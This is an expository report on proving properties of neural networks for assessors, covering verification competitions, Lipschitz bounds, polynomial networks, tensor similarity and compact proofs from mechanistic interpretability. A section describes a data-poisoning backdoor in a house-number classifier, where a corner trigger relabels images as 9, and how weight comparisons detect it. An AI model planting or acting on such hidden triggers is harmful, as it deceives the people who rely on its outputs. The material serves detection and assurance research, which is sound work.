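No known method avoids a very long search in every case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that shows why. Each problem encodes a 3-SAT logic puzzle as a network with one hidden layer. The puzzle is to find true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 exactly when that condition fails, so one unit per condition can detect failures. Further units rule out values between 0 and 1. A counterexample to the network's specification is then a solution to the puzzle.

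A method that always found counterexamples quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, along with thousands of other problems that have no known fast general method. A claim that a counterexample exists is easy to check once the state of every ReLU is given, because only a linear problem remains. Together, these facts make the question NP-complete. This describes the worst case, and many practical cases are easier. Four tools in the competition solved all 100 of these puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

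Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are harder to verify. Their attention mechanism multiplies together values computed from the input, so the problem stays nonlinear even when the state of every unit is fixed. In 2024 Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved that no algorithm can always decide whether some input produces a given output for transformer encoders in the idealised form theorists usually study. The question becomes decidable with the fixed-width arithmetic that real computers use, but in some settings it is provably harder than any problem in NP.

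### What the tools manage today

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition gives the best picture of current limits. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. The table gives its results on seven sets of problems.

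| Network | Parameters | Inputs covered by each proof | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, turn advice to avoid aircraft collisions | 13,000 | Regions of a 5-input space | 186 of 186 (139 proved) |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within set limits, 2 to 6 inputs | 12 of 12 (6 proved) |
| Random lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | A whole square, 2 inputs | 32 of 32 (20 proved) |
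| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A box around rewordings of one sentence, 30 inputs | 1,080 of 1,080 (418 proved) |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to one image | 160 of 200 (127 proved) |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one image, from one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 (all proved) |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 per pixel value to one image | 123 of 200 (all proved) |

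Verification of small networks has improved. The ACAS Xu problems originally took between seconds and days to solve, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of the problems, each within a 116-second limit.

The number of inputs matters at least as much as the number of weights. A tool can divide a two-dimensional square into thousands of small pieces and bound the network's output on each, which helps explain how it can cover the whole domain of a lattice network with 67 million parameters. A small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving each input's range once would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Proofs about images therefore cover only inputs close to individual images. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) noted that most work in the field concerned the robustness of image classifiers, and most of the 2026 problems are still local.

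The organisers of the CIFAR-100 and transformer problems removed images that a simple method could verify, so solving 123 out of 200 does not mean that the tool would fail on 38 per cent of ordinary images. One tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the team that proposed these problems had also removed most of those with counterexamples, so the set was unlikely to expose a faulty tool.

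Some properties are physically meaningful but cover only a tiny range of conditions. One set of 100 problems concerns a robot's camera moving indoors, which is much closer to real use than arbitrary pixel noise. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of them, but the example movements in the report are a hundredth of a millimetre and a four-thousandth of a degree.

Of these, the sentence classifiers are the closest to a language application. They were proposed with EU rules in mind that require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, since a classifier might detect when a user asks. The tools found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, even though the networks had been trained to resist such changes. A proof in the other 418 cases covers a small classifier whose input is 30 numbers. It does not cover the separate language model that converts each sentence into those numbers, or a rewording that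 falls outside the box.

Attempts to prove monotonicity, meaning that a larger input gives a larger output, have had mixed results. The tools proved all 194 properties of a set of networks for database and video software, including some monotonicity properties. On ACAS Xu networks, they found counterexamples for all 50 monotonicity queries. A provider should not expect a network to be monotonic just because it would make sense for it to be.

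### Building the property in

A developer can choose an architecture or training method that ensures a network has a property, or at least makes the property easier to prove.

For monotonicity, the developer can store a number for each weight and use its square in the network. Training can change the stored number freely, but the weight is never negative. If every weight on the paths from income to the score is such a square, the network passes the sign check after every training step, and the assessor only has to confirm that the architecture is as described. The method also restricts the functions the network can represent. With non-negative weights and ordinary ReLUs, each additional unit of income must add at least as much to the score as the one before. In the toy score, for example, at a debt of 20, a unit of income adds nothing at first, then 1 point, then 2. A lender would probably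 want a score that levels off as income rises, which other increasing units allow. For example, 100 − ReLU(100 − x) rises with x up to 100 and then stays flat, and the weights on its only path have a product of (−1)·(−1) = 1.

For robustness, the developer can keep the norm of every layer at or below 1 during training, which also keeps the product at or below 1 for any number of layers. The developer can then have the network refer cases too close to the boundary to a person. Suppose the lender sends every applicant whose score is within 4.05 points of the cut-off to a loan officer. Every automatic decision is then proved stable against changes of less than 1 in the applicant's figures. Researchers call networks with such a rule built in globally robust. Because the guarantee also covers applicants nobody has seen yet, it is a domain claim. But the developer needs data, not just the weights,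 to find out how many applicants the loan officer will have to see, which would be nearly everyone if the bound were uselessly high.

*LipNeXt* (2026) presents an architecture for image classifiers with built-in, Lipschitz-based robustness and billions of parameters, whereas the gains from earlier designs soon levelled off as models grew. The paper reports higher ordinary and certified accuracy than earlier methods on four image datasets. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly under every change up to a given size.

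Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained with a different method, which makes range propagation tighter. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, one network classified 83.5 per cent of test images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 66.0 per cent for changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 had an ordinary accuracy of 57.2 per cent and a certified accuracy of 35.5 per cent for changes of that size.

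A wider version of the first network had a higher ordinary accuracy, 85.4 per cent, but a lower certified accuracy, 60.3 per cent. The lower certified figure does not show that the wider network is less robust, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3 per cent of its images, even with 1,000 seconds for each, compared with 6.6 per cent of the narrower network's. If the unresolved images all turned out to be robust, the wider network would be the more robust of the two. An assessor who compared only the certified figures might therefore prefer a network because it is easier to verify. An assessor can avoid this by also asking for the accuracy under attack. *LiST* explains that the true figure lies between the two, because attacks can miss the worst case and so overestimate robustness, while certificates underestimate it.

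### Language models

The standard attention mechanism has no finite Lipschitz bound over all inputs. It multiplies values derived from the input by each other, so its slope can keep growing as the inputs grow, just as the slope of x² does. Replacing the multiplication with a measure of distance gives a finite bound, but according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), that bound still depends on the length of the text.

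Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with a bound enforced at every step. They rescaled attention, removed the usual normalisation layers, averaged each layer's output with its input instead of adding the two, and limited the norms of the weight matrices. Their largest models had 145 million parameters and learned to predict the next token, or piece of a word, in internet text. The unconstrained baseline predicted 39.4 per cent of tokens correctly, while a model with a bound of 10 predicted 21.2 per cent. To match the baseline, they had to relax the weight limits until the bound reached 10²⁶⁴ and train on four times as much text.

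A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to guarantee anything useful. Most of its size is probably slack that builds up when bounds are multiplied across many layers. In a sample of 393,000 tokens, the constrained model's internal values never exceeded 160, while the baseline's reached 148,480, so the constrained model seems much better behaved than its bound guarantees. But these values were measured on a sample, so an assessor would have to treat them as test results.

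Even the bound of 10 does not help much with text, because texts differ by whole tokens rather than by small amounts. Newhouse and colleagues limit the numbers representing each token to a size of 1, so exchanging one token for another can move the input by up to 2. The bound then allows the output to move by up to 20. But no internal value in this model exceeds a size of 1 before the last step multiplies by 8, so any two outputs differ by at most about 16 anyway, and the bound excludes nothing when a token is exchanged.

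Small models and better training improve the trade-off. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60 per cent accuracy on text by Shakespeare. On CIFAR-10, two simple networks both reached about 45 per cent accuracy, but one had a bound of 7,618.8 and the other a bound of 15.2. Newhouse and colleagues trained the second network with a different optimiser and a limit on the norms. A high bound can therefore result from careless training as well as from a hard task.

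Later work has not yet changed this conclusion for language models. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites the experiments and studies theoretically which functions transformers with such limits can approximate. The largest models with useful Lipschitz certificates, such as those in *LipNeXt*, classify images.

### Bounds an assessor could use

Proofs from weights are most useful to an assessor when the network, such as a credit scoring model or simple controller, has few inputs and the property is stated in terms of those inputs. For networks with up to a few thousand weights, and sometimes far more, a provider can realistically prove limits on the output over the whole operating domain. It can also prove monotonicity if it trained the network to be monotonic, as with Liu and colleagues' 28-feature loan network. The assessor should ask for the exact input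 region and the units, and should treat every timeout as an unknown result.

For image classifiers with millions of weights, the usable proofs show that small pixel changes to particular images will not change the classification. A certified accuracy of 66 per cent on a test set is stronger evidence than the same score against a few attacks, because no attack within the stated size can reduce it. But it is measured on a sample, so it does not guarantee that the decision on a new image is robust. A globally robust network can provide that guarantee by checking the margin for each new image, but this is practical only if it does not refer too many cases to a human.

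The strongest proofs are mostly available for systems that providers assess themselves under the AI Act, such as credit scoring systems. Notified bodies assess some biometric systems, but a face recognition system works on images, so its provider can usually offer proofs only about pixel changes. Those proofs would support a claim that the system resists adversarial examples, but they would not cover changes in ageing, lighting or camera angle unless someone first defined these changes as a precise set of inputs.

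Neither norm bounds nor solvers currently give an assessor a useful guarantee over all prompts for a general language model. As with the sentence classifiers, a provider could still prove something about a small classifier that screens a language model's inputs, but it would need to state clearly that the proof does not cover the language model itself.

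## What more can be proved when a network is built from polynomials?

Solvers for ReLU networks have to search because each unit can be on or off, and the network follows a different linear formula for each combination. A network that only adds and multiplies follows one formula for every input, a polynomial such as 3x − 0.01x², and anyone with the weights can in principle calculate its coefficients. Two polynomials are the same function exactly when their coefficients match, so comparing coefficients can prove that two networks agree on every input.

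### Layers that multiply

Where a ReLU unit transforms one weighted sum of its inputs, a unit in a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums and multiplies them. A lender could score applicants with a single unit of this kind:

g(income, debt) = income · (3 − 0.01·income − 0.005·debt)

The 3 is the weight on a constant input of 1, which lets the layer represent linear terms as well as products. The score multiplies out to 3·income − 0.01·income² − 0.005·income·debt. Like the toy ReLU score, it lies between 0 and 200 when income and debt are between 0 and 100, but it flattens as income rises, which a lender would probably prefer.

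The slope of this score in income is 3 − 0.02·income − 0.005·debt. Its lowest value on the domain is 0.5, where both figures are 100, so the score rises with income throughout the domain. The same check works for any network with one bilinear layer. The output of such a network is quadratic, so its slope in any input is linear, and we can find the lowest slope over a box by setting each input separately to whichever end of its range gives the lower value. If the lowest slope is negative, the score falls at that point as the input rises. The check therefore always determines whether the score ever falls as the input rises, whereas sign verification can be inconclusive.

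The proof does not extend far beyond the domain. The clerk's mistaken income of 40,000, with a debt of 20, would give a score of −15,884,000. A quadratic in income can always rise with income only if its squared term is zero or the inputs are limited. With a nonzero squared term, its slope also grows without limit, so it has no finite Lipschitz bound over all inputs, although every ReLU network has one.

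Limits on the output can be exact too. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) arrange the weights behind each output in a matrix that records how pairs of inputs interact, then split the matrix into eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a pattern that adds to the output its eigenvalue times the square of its match with the input. For x₁·x₂ the eigenvalues are ½ and −½, so for inputs of length r the output lies between −r²/2 and r²/2, and it reaches both limits. In networks trained on handwritten digits, keeping only a handful of eigenvectors for each digit preserved almost all the accuracy. Without running a network, they also used its eigenvectors to construct masks that made it misread digits. They suggest that bounding the weights left out of such a simplified description could prove limits on a layer's output, but they do not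 do this.

### Attention and depth

A transformer's attention mechanism gives each pair of tokens a score for how much one should draw on the other. The standard version, softmax, takes exponentials of these scores and divides by their sum, and neither step is polynomial. Bilinear attention instead computes two scores for each pair and multiplies them. Each score has degree 2 because it multiplies numbers from two tokens, so their product has degree 4. Multiplying this product by the information passed between the tokens, which has degree 1, gives an output of degree 5. Unlike softmax weights, the products of scores can be negative and need not add up to 1.

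Stacking layers multiplies their degrees. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) showed that L stacked bilinear layers give a polynomial of degree up to 2^L. Three layers, each 256 units wide, have about 400,000 weights and give a polynomial of degree up to 8. A table with one entry for every ordered choice of eight inputs, counting the constant as an input, would have about 2 × 10¹⁹ entries for each output. A table with several indices is called a tensor, and a tensor network stores one in compressed form. Some calculations on the full tensor can be done layer by layer, without writing it out.

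A single non-polynomial component is enough to break this exactness. *Reading Why* (2026) presents a small text classifier built only from polynomials, in which the calculated contributions of the individual words add up to the model's score. Replacing its bilinear layer with one that uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, lowered accuracy only slightly, from 79.0 to 77.1 per cent, but the contributions no longer added up to the score. The median gap was 0.004 and the largest was 6.

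The large language models in general use are not polynomials. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), layers called SwiGLU are standard in many open-source models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. A SwiGLU layer multiplies two weighted sums, but first passes one of them through a non-polynomial function. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes a way to write an entire standard transformer as a single tensor, but that tensor depends on the input, so a statement about it covers only one input at a time. *Learnable Low-Rank Polynomial Sketch for Effective Linear Attention* (2026) explains that polynomials can closely approximate softmax. A proof about the approximation would cover the original model only if someone also bounded the error.

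### Different weights, same function

Suppose one network computes x₁·x₂ with x₁ as the left factor and x₂ as the right, and another network has the factors the other way round. They compute the same function with different weights. The first network's table of coefficients has a 1 in row 1, column 2, while the second's has a 1 in row 2, column 1. All other entries in both tables are 0.

Cosine similarity is a common way to compare two tables. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the tables' lengths, where a table's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Here no position has a nonzero entry in both tables, so the similarity is 0, as if the networks had nothing in common.

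Symmetrisation removes this false difference by averaging each entry with its mirror image across the diagonal. Both tables then have ½ in each of the two positions, and their similarity is 1. The averaging does not change the output. In the first table, it moves ½ from one position to the other, which adds ½x₂x₁ − ½x₁x₂ = 0 to the output on every input. For polynomials of higher degree, symmetrisation averages over every ordering of the indices.

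The tensor similarity of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues is the cosine similarity of the symmetrised tensors:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ · ‖B‖)

Here ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖A‖ is the length of A. The central theorem is that the score is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other on every input. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the score, which is a cosine, equals 1 only when one tensor is a positive multiple of the other. Every polynomial of a given degree has exactly one symmetric tensor, so proportional tensors mean proportional functions.

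The positive multiple can change a decision that depends on a threshold. If the lender triples every score but keeps its approval threshold at 25, the old and new networks have a similarity of 1, yet an applicant who scored 10 now scores 30 and gets a loan. The assessor should therefore also check that the tensors have the same length. For a classifier that picks the class with the highest output, the multiple does not change the choice.

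Computing the same function is also a stricter condition than sharing an interpretation, meaning a short description of the algorithm a model follows. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) studies whether two different models share an interpretation.

### The Gaussian version

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also define a version of the score with a meaning in terms of outputs. If the inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve, the average product of two networks' outputs can be calculated exactly from their tensors. For quadratics without linear or constant terms, it is

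2·⟨A, B⟩ + tr(A)·tr(B),

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. Dividing by the corresponding lengths gives a score between −1 and 1, as before. Both versions give 1 only for proportional functions, but they can disagree elsewhere. The functions x₁² and x₂² score 0 in the plain version and 1/3 in the Gaussian one, so a certificate that reports a score has to specify the version.

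Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how well tensor similarity tracks similarity of outputs on other kinds of input. They trained small networks to find the second-highest of four numbers drawn from nine distributions. The correlation between the two measures exceeded 0.9 for eight of the distributions. It fell to 0.61 when the fourth number was always −10, probably because many weights then had no effect on the answer.

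The paper compares deep networks layer by layer instead of writing out the full tensor. It measures how much each unit in one network's first layer overlaps with each unit in the other's, uses these overlaps to compare the second layers, and continues to the output. This takes only a few matrix multiplications per layer. In a post about the paper, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call the result a "very tight approximation".

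The algorithm in the paper's appendix can be a poor measure of similarity between deep networks. It leaves out the trace term and symmetrises only within each layer. Suppose one network computes (x₁x₂)·(x₃x₄) and another computes (x₁x₃)·(x₂x₄). These are the same function, but the algorithm gives a score of 0 because no first-layer unit in one network overlaps with any in the other. A score of exactly 1 still proves that the functions are proportional, but a low score does not prove that two deep networks differ.

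### A backdoor on street numbers

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether the score reveals a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They trained a network with one bilinear layer to read digits in photographs of house numbers. They then continued training after stamping a small black diamond in the upper-right corner of 10 per cent of the images and labelling those images as 9. The attack succeeded on 96 per cent of stamped images, while accuracy on clean test images was 81 per cent, so the usual accuracy figures did not reveal the backdoor.

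They saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, before and after the attack and compared them in pairs. The separation in the table is the average similarity of pairs from the same side of the attack minus the average similarity of pairs from opposite sides. A higher figure means the method distinguishes the two groups more clearly.

| What the method compares | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
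| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all classes | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, class 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity showed the change without the trigger, and more clearly than clean images or raw weights did. But the experiment compares versions of the network from before and after the attack. An assessor who receives only the finished network has no clean version to compare it with, and finding a backdoor in a single network is harder.

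The figure for class 9 also depends on knowing which class the attacker chose. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that using it directly "would be cheating". They say tracing the change to particular weights would point mostly to class 9, although class 4 was affected too. An assessor could also compute the score for all ten classes and look for the one that changed most.

A change that is not malicious can also lower the score. In another experiment on the same images, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues introduced the digits in stages, later left out the 9s so that the network forgot them, and then brought them back. The score for class 9 fell when the 9s were removed and recovered when they were restored, but stayed high when training continued on unchanged data. An assessor can therefore use the score to detect that an update changed how a network recognises 9s, but not to determine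 whether the cause was a backdoor or better training data.

### Why 0.995 is not nearly a proof

A score just below 1 does not limit how far two networks can differ on a particular input. The functions x₁² and x₁² + 0.1·x₂² have the symmetric tables

(1, 0; 0, 0) and (1, 0; 0, 0.1),

with a semicolon between rows. The matching products add up to 1, and the lengths are 1 and √1.01, so the plain score is 1/√1.01 ≈ 0.995. The Gaussian score is about 0.996. Yet at x₂ = 100 the functions differ by 1,000, and the gap keeps growing with x₂.

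The gap can also matter inside the operating domain. Suppose the lender retrains its bilinear score and the weight on debt changes from −0.005 to −0.006. With the constant counted as a third input, the plain similarity of the old and new versions is 0.99999994. The difference from 1 is about the size of a rounding error in single-precision arithmetic, which many networks use. But an applicant with an income of 100 and a debt of 100 loses 10 points. If the lender recorded both figures in units of 100,000 euros and adjusted the weights to match, every applicant's old and new scores would stay the same, but the similarity would be 0.9996. A rule that accepts any update with a similarity above 0.99 would therefore be arbitrary.

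The difference between the two tensors is more useful because it gives a worst-case bound when the inputs are limited. For polynomials of degree n, the outputs differ by at most the length of this difference times the nth power of the input's length, counting its constant entry. For the lender's update, the bound is 0.000707 · 20,001 ≈ 14.1 points across the domain, and the true maximum difference is 10.

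This bound loosens quickly with depth. For an image with 1,024 pixel values between 0 and 1, one bilinear layer gives a multiplier of up to 1,025. Three layers have degree 8, and the multiplier can reach about 10¹², so even a tiny difference in the coefficients can make the bound vacuous. Dooms and colleagues have a similar problem with compression. They can shrink a network while guaranteeing that its tensor stays within a chosen relative distance of the original. In tests on a three-layer digit classifier, they removed about 70 per cent of the internal dimensions without losing accuracy, but they leave linking the tensor guarantee to accuracy for future work.

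### How well polynomial networks perform

These methods are useful only if developers are willing to build such networks. The best evidence in favour of these networks concerns bilinear layers in otherwise standard transformers. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) compared layer types using equal numbers of weights and equal amounts of computation. Log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.648 with bilinear layers and 1.636 with SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues found that a small SwiGLU model needed 6 per cent less training to match a bilinear one, but that the two performed almost equally after the same training time.

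Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. They gradually made the activation function in its SwiGLU layers linear, until the layers were bilinear. After training on 400 million tokens, the converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained in the usual way. The converted model was not a polynomial because it still used softmax attention. A proof about it also would not apply to the original TinyLlama.

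Replacing attention as well has been tested less. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026) reports on four language models with about 500 million parameters. The version with bilinear layers and bilinear attention needed about 4 per cent more data to reach the same loss, and it had 10 per cent more parameters. The bilinear versions had done much worse in earlier runs with smaller models. Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15 per cent worse and 10 per cent better than softmax. The models also normalised some values inside attention, so even the bilinear ones were not fully polynomial.

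Dooms and colleagues report that networks with one to four bilinear layers classify images of house numbers with 83.8 to 86.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.7 to 88.0 per cent for ReLU networks of the same depth. This loss of about two percentage points is the more relevant figure for a provider of a small, specialised system.

These results make it plausible that polynomial networks of moderate size perform nearly as well as standard ones. They do not show that a fully polynomial model can match the most capable language models. Most of the evidence also comes from advocates of the approach, since Riggs and Dooms both helped write the paper on tensor similarity. Shazeer's experiment is an exception, but it kept softmax attention. None of these experiments used loan applications or similar tabular data, so a lender would have to compare the options on its own records.

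### Comparing a certified version with an update

The most practical use for an assessor is to check whether an earlier proof still applies to a new version of a network. A developer may reorder the network's units, swap left and right factors, or merge a scaling step into the next layer, each of which changes the stored weights but not the function. If both versions are polynomial networks, a score of exactly 1 and equal tensor lengths show that every property proved for the old version holds for the new one. Rounding can affect the computed values, so the assessor should ask for exact arithmetic or a proved limit on the numerical error. For a small network, comparing the symmetrised coefficients directly is simpler.

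If the function has changed, the assessor can ask for a bound on the difference over the operating domain. The lender's update lowers scores by at most 10 points and never raises them, so the old range of 0 to 200 becomes −10 to 200 without a new analysis of the whole network. The proof that scores rise with income does not carry over, because a small change in output can reverse a slope. The lender has to repeat the slope check, which now gives a minimum slope of 0.4 instead of 0.5.

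Worst-case bounds are usually too loose for larger polynomial networks, but the scores for individual outputs can still guide testing. If an update to a digit reader mainly changes class 9, the assessor can test that class more heavily and ask the provider to explain the change. The other classes still need some testing, because even a class with a high score can change a lot on a few inputs.

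## Can an explanation of a model's workings shorten the proof?

Solvers, range propagation and Lipschitz bounds work the same way whatever task a network has learned, but someone who knew how the network does its task might be able to skip most of the checking. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithm a network has learned, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned such explanations into proofs that a network reaches a certain accuracy. A proof is compact if a computer can carry it out in far fewer steps than running the network on every input would take.

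### A program and a theorem

A compact proof consists of a program that computes a number from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network of the given architecture, this number never exceeds the network's accuracy. Running the program on a particular network therefore gives a lower bound on its accuracy.

The explanation guides the design of the program, but the argument does not depend on the explanation being true. Suppose a researcher believes that one part of a network hardly affects the output. The program calculates the most harm that part could do and allows for it in the bound. If the researcher is wrong, the bound will be low but still valid, so an assessor can rely on it without believing the explanation. The assessor needs to check the argument only once for each architecture, and can then rerun the program whenever the provider retrains the network.

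The aim is to find a useful program between two extremes. One always outputs zero, which is a valid but vacuous bound. The other runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but may take far too long.

As with comparisons of polynomial networks, a complete certificate also needs limits on the rounding errors, both in the program and in the network.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

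Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had about 8,300 weights, a single layer with one attention head, and no ReLU units. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences. Four was the greatest length for which the researchers could feasibly run every sequence.

The networks had learned a simple algorithm. The attention head gives each number a weight that depends almost entirely on its size and is multiplied by about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1. It then copies the numbers into the output in proportion to their weights. For the sequence 40, 40, 41, 40, the 41 gets about 53 per cent of the attention, more than the three 40s combined. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference. Copying is unreliable only for numbers up to about 6, and only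 2,401 sequences consist entirely of such numbers.

The first compact proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. A mixture of different smaller numbers cannot distort the network's output more than copies of the worst one would, so the program only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are about 87,000 such combinations, and the program tries each with different numbers of copies. It counts an ordinary sequence as correct only if the network is correct on all the simpler sequences that represent it.

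The researchers then wrote 100 shorter programs that use more of the explanation. Some treat all numbers well below the largest as if each were the most misleading of them, instead of trying every possible third number. Others replace the attention scores with their main pattern and a worst-case allowance for the rest. This approximates the scores well because the main pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for five of the 102 strategies.

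| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% (exact) |
| Examine three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Examine two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplify the direct path from the last number to the output, with a crude error limit | 2 million | 0.0003% |

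The last bound guarantees correct answers on about 57 sequences. A network that always answered 63 would be right on 6.1 per cent of all sequences, so this bound is vacuous.

The correction for shared variables doubles the bound with almost no extra computation. Without it, the program adds the separate minimums of two parts of the calculation. As in range propagation, this loses precision when both parts depend on the same number, because they may never reach their minimums together. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the minimums. They knew where to apply the correction because their explanation of the model showed which parts vary with which numbers.

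The shortcut matters more for longer sequences. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, testing every possible sequence would take about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The program that examines three numbers at a time took under two minutes and proved an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent. The true accuracy, which the researchers could only estimate by sampling, was about 99.5 per cent.

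These bounds are still much less precise than an ordinary test. For the four-number task, testing the model on 10,000 random sequences would usually measure its accuracy to within a tenth of a percentage point, while the 34-million-step proof gives a bound more than four points below the true accuracy. Unlike the test, the proof does not depend on a sample that might be unlucky. But a provider worried about one failure in a million would need a bound of 99.9999 per cent, which a method that loses several points cannot supply.

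### A test for explanations

Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. But among proofs of the same length, bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better, meaning their attention scores were closer to a single pattern. A compact proof can therefore measure how good an explanation is.

Such a measure is needed because plausible explanations can be wrong. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case that Wu and others pointed out in 2024. Two research teams studied the same network, trained on group operations (a generalisation of addition and multiplication), and published explanations that both looked valid but contradicted each other. With compact proofs, researchers can turn each explanation into a program and compare the bounds and running times. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because the method accounts for many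 qualities of a good explanation. Jaburi contributed to one of the proofs by Gross and colleagues, and so is not a neutral judge.

An assessor could apply the same test to an interpretability report that a provider submits as evidence that it understands its model. The assessor would ask what the explanation proves about the model's accuracy, and how much of the model a program still has to check by brute force.

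### Accuracy on which inputs?

An accuracy bound is an average over inputs, so it holds only for the input distribution used to calculate it. Gross and colleagues treated all sequences as equally likely. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, studied the same kind of task but counted only sequences without repeated numbers, which make up 90.9 per cent of sequences of four numbers from 0 to 63. A bound of 95.3 per cent over all sequences allows errors on up to 4.7 per cent of them. Even if all these errors fell on sequences without repeats, the network would be right on at least 94.8 per cent of those.

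The same reasoning works whenever the two distributions are similar. If no input is more than twice as likely in use as under the named distribution, the error rate can at most double, so the network is right at least 90.6 per cent of the time. If some inputs are more than about 21 times as likely, this calculation gives no guarantee. If someone enters only numbers from 0 to 6, sequences of those numbers become about 7,000 times as likely, and copying is least reliable on them.

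Gross and colleagues can adapt their method to other distributions if someone specifies them. A lender has no formula for who will apply for a loan or for the correct output, which depends on who repays. It could prove its network's accuracy on past loans, but running the network on half a million records is easier. Compact proofs of accuracy suit tasks with a precise rule for the correct output, and most of the high-risk uses in the AI Act have no such rule.

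### Why small errors grow

The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying four matrices together. The product is very close to a single simple pattern, but calculating it in full is one of the computation-heavy steps the researchers wanted to avoid. They tried simplifying each matrix separately and then bounding the resulting error. What remained of each matrix looked like noise, and they couldn't show that the noise in one would cancel the noise in another, so they had to assume the worst combination. This made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial.

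Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors. For example, if we know each of 50 numbers to within 10 per cent, their product could be up to 117 times our estimate. If the errors are random and independent, the product will usually be within a factor of three. But we cannot use the smaller figure in a proof without showing that the errors are random and independent.

An explanation can shorten the proof only if one exists, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why noise fails to build up across a network's layers. Without one, the researcher must either do the full calculation or accept a bound that may be vacuous, and each extra layer makes the choice worse. The networks Gross and colleagues studied were also unusually simple, without the ReLU and normalisation layers of ordinary transformers. They chose modular addition, in which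 numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, as the next task for a transformer with a ReLU layer. They say it is an open question whether the approach can work for larger models, and suggest replacing worst-case limits with claims about typical behaviour.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, has been developing this weaker alternative. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed analysing networks with heuristic arguments. Such an argument treats quantities as independent unless someone points out a connection between them, and it produces an estimate that further information can overturn.

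An explanation could greatly reduce the number of inputs needed, as an example in ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows. Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it directly would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, while estimating the three separate probabilities would take about three million. But if all three conditions hold for the same inputs, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ is too low by a factor of a trillion.

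For a neural network, the calculation follows a distribution of values through the layers. Take the toy credit score, 0.5·ReLU(2·income − debt) + ReLU(income − 3·debt), and suppose that income and debt are independent and follow the standard bell curve. (Real incomes do not, but this makes the arithmetic easy.) The calculation takes three steps:

- The input to the first unit follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24, and the input to the second has a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.16.
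- A ReLU turns a bell curve centred on zero into values with an average of 0.399 times the standard deviation, which gives 0.89 and 1.26.
- The average score is 0.5·0.89 + 1.26 ≈ 1.71.

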